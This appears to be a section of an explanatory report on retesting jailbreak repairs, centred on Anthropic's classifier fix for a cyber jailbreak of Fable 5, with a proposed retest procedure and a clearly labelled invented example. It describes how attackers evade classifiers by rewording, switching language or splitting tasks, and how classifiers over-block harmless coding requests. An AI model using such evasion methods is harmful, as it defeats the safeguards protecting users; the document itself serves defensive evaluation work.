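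Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how much they differed. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the technique works less than 1% of the time. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the classifier took to train, so the 18 days between the suspension and the end of the controls are only an upper limit on the repair time.

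Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate for these errors. Its announcement on X, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), describes a new set of classifiers that block "more cybersecurity tasks", which suggests that the repair covered more than Amazon's technique.

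Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. If Anthropic's figure is right, a creator can block the technique, but doing so weakens the model for defenders, as she predicted.

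A user whose request is blocked may still get help, because Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit. The 99% figure therefore describes only Fable 5's own behavior.

In September, two months after the repair, Anthropic changed its safeguards again to allow much of the work that the repair had been meant to block. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards released with that model produce 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because people may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits.

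### Why blocking one technique isn't enough

If a creator trains a classifier on hundreds of versions of a reported prompt and tests it on more versions written in the same way, the classifier will probably score well even if it has only learned to recognise a phrase or a format. An attacker it blocks will change those features first, by giving a different reason for the request, using another language or dividing the task into smaller parts.

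Anthropic's repair may stop many variants of the reported technique, since it appears to block a wider range of tasks. The 99% figure doesn't measure this because it covers only the technique itself. OpenAI likewise blocked the best jailbreak that its automated search found in GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI expected more red teaming to find others.

Rewording a request is less useful against a repair that detects the dangerous result. For example, if Tolland's classifier can recognise a ransomware component in Wren's answer, it doesn't matter much how the user asked for it. This approach was harder to use for Fable 5 because the result, a list of flaws with repairs, is also what a defender wants.

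### A retest procedure

The retest should use the same criterion for failure as the original test, and the tester should decide beforehand which results would be good enough to close the report. The retest has five parts.

1. **The original finding.** The tester sends the saved messages again from new accounts, at least as many times as before. If the creator still has the old version, the tester should send them there too, in case the technique had stopped working for some unrelated reason. The tester judges the answer the user would receive, even if a fallback model wrote it.
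2. **Fresh variants.** People outside the repair team write new versions of the attack and keep them secret until the repair is finished. These should differ in more than wording, for example in language, number of messages and the purpose the user claims. If the repair team later studies the variants that succeeded, the next retest needs a new set.
3. **Matched harmless requests.** The tester sends the same legitimate requests before and after the repair and counts how many the system newly blocks. They should resemble the attack closely. For Fable 5, they would include a programmer's request to correct an ordinary bug.
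4. **Earlier vulnerabilities.** The tester repeats attacks that the creator has already repaired, which software engineers call regression testing, because a new repair can reopen an old gap. The expected results need dates. A test written in July that expected Fable to refuse all searches for vulnerabilities would wrongly fail Fable 5.1.
5. **Monitoring after release.** The creator searches real use for the technique and its close relatives, follows complaints about blocked requests, and repeats a small version of the retest after every update.

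Monitoring depends on having conversations to search. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly so that it could study jailbreaks. It has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention until it finishes building a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. This improves those customers' privacy but may make jailbreaks in their conversations harder to trace.

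Ideally, someone other than the creator runs the first four parts. The outside tester must also confirm that they are testing the repaired version, since a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's final repair of GPT-5.5.

### Before and after an invented repair

Suppose Tolland adds a classifier to stop the technique that the outside group reported. It trains the classifier on the reported prompts and ten variants, while the group writes ten other variants and withholds them. **All the numbers in this table are invented.**

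| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reported technique, successful attempts | 140 of 200 (70%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Ten variants used in the repair, 20 attempts each | 120 of 200 (60%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Ten withheld variants, 20 attempts each | 110 of 200 (55%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Withheld variants that worked at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Twenty earlier vulnerabilities, 10 attempts each | 2 of 200 (1%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
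| Matched harmless requests blocked | 8 of 400 (2%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |

More than a third of attempts with the withheld variants still succeed, even though Tolland could truthfully announce that its repair blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker needs only one variant that works. Ten variants are enough to show that the gap is still open, but too few to estimate what share of all variants would pass. The 95% interval for six out of ten is about 26% to 88%. The large difference between the two sets of variants, 2% against 35%, suggests that the classifier learned the features of its examples better than the danger they had in common.

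The increase in earlier vulnerabilities needs a separate explanation. Suppose ten of the 12 successes come from one old jailbreak. Tolland had blocked it with a line in the system prompt, then deleted the line because the new classifier seemed to make it unnecessary. Without the regression test, Tolland would not have noticed that it had reopened one vulnerability while repairing another.

The classifier also blocks an extra 7% of the harmless requests, which is 700 more a day if users send Wren 10,000 of them. Tolland might still keep the classifier for now, since attackers may already know the reported technique, but it should restore the deleted line and leave the report open. For its next attempt, it could train a classifier on the answers, then ask the group for a new set of withheld variants.

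### Do old jailbreaks come back?

The bounty operator 0DIN tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. Some old jailbreaks clearly still work on new models, although fewer seem to work on each new Anthropic model.

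These counts don't measure how often repairs fail, because Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks are in the catalogue, how many times each was tried, or whether Anthropic had ever tried to repair the ones that still worked. 0DIN also sells a scanner for such tests, so it benefits when readers worry about old jailbreaks. Its account of the suspension is unreliable because 0DIN blames a public jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, while Anthropic and the press trace the order to Amazon's report.

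For each serious finding, creators could provide better evidence by publishing the dates of the report, the first block and the successful retest, and whether the problem later returned. They would need to keep testing new versions. Fable 5.1 came out two months after the repair, and MacRumors dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, so a retest from July is two versions old.

### Should guardrails come as early as possible?

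The Presidio framework recommends that creators "shift left", a term from software engineering for moving tests and safeguards to an earlier stage of a product's life. In direct use, this means adding guardrails before release instead of waiting for users to find problems. The World Economic Forum argues that late repairs can be expensive. For example, some countries let people ask creators to delete their personal information from a model, and the creator may have to retrain the model to comply.

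Guardrails added early, such as safety training, also remain part of the model, while a classifier protects only the requests that pass through it. Safety training still has an effect when a programmer omits the system prompt, when an adapter builds a product on the model, or when Anthropic gives a partner Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers.

The Fable 5 case shows the advantage of a later guardrail. Anthropic could train a new classifier without retraining Fable 5, so it had a repair within 18 days and could loosen the rules again by September. If the model's own refusals had been the only protection, Anthropic would have had to change the model and check that nothing else had got worse. More work before launch might not have prevented the problem. Anthropic, two governments and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Amazon still found a gap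 within two days of release.

The classifier isn't completely separate from the model. The first stage of Fable 5's cyber classifier reads the model's internal activations, so Anthropic would probably have to retrain that stage for a new model.

The framework's summary calls for guardrails at the earliest stage possible, but its detailed discussion is less absolute. It tells creators to consider cost, the model's creativity and how well a guardrail works at each stage, and ends by recommending guardrails "where most effective". The second recommendation is easier to defend. The paper supports its case with examples and experience from software, but doesn't measure what early and late repairs to AI models cost.

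A creator could decide where to put a rule partly by how likely the rule is to change. A refusal to help make nerve agents should last for years, so it belongs in safety training, with a classifier as a second layer. Anthropic's rule on searching for software flaws changed within months, so a classifier is the better place for it. A quick repair also requires preparation. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards, and the classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8 were running when Amazon's report arrived. A creator that starts building such a system only after its first serious report may be able to do little in the meantime except change the system prompt or turn the model off.
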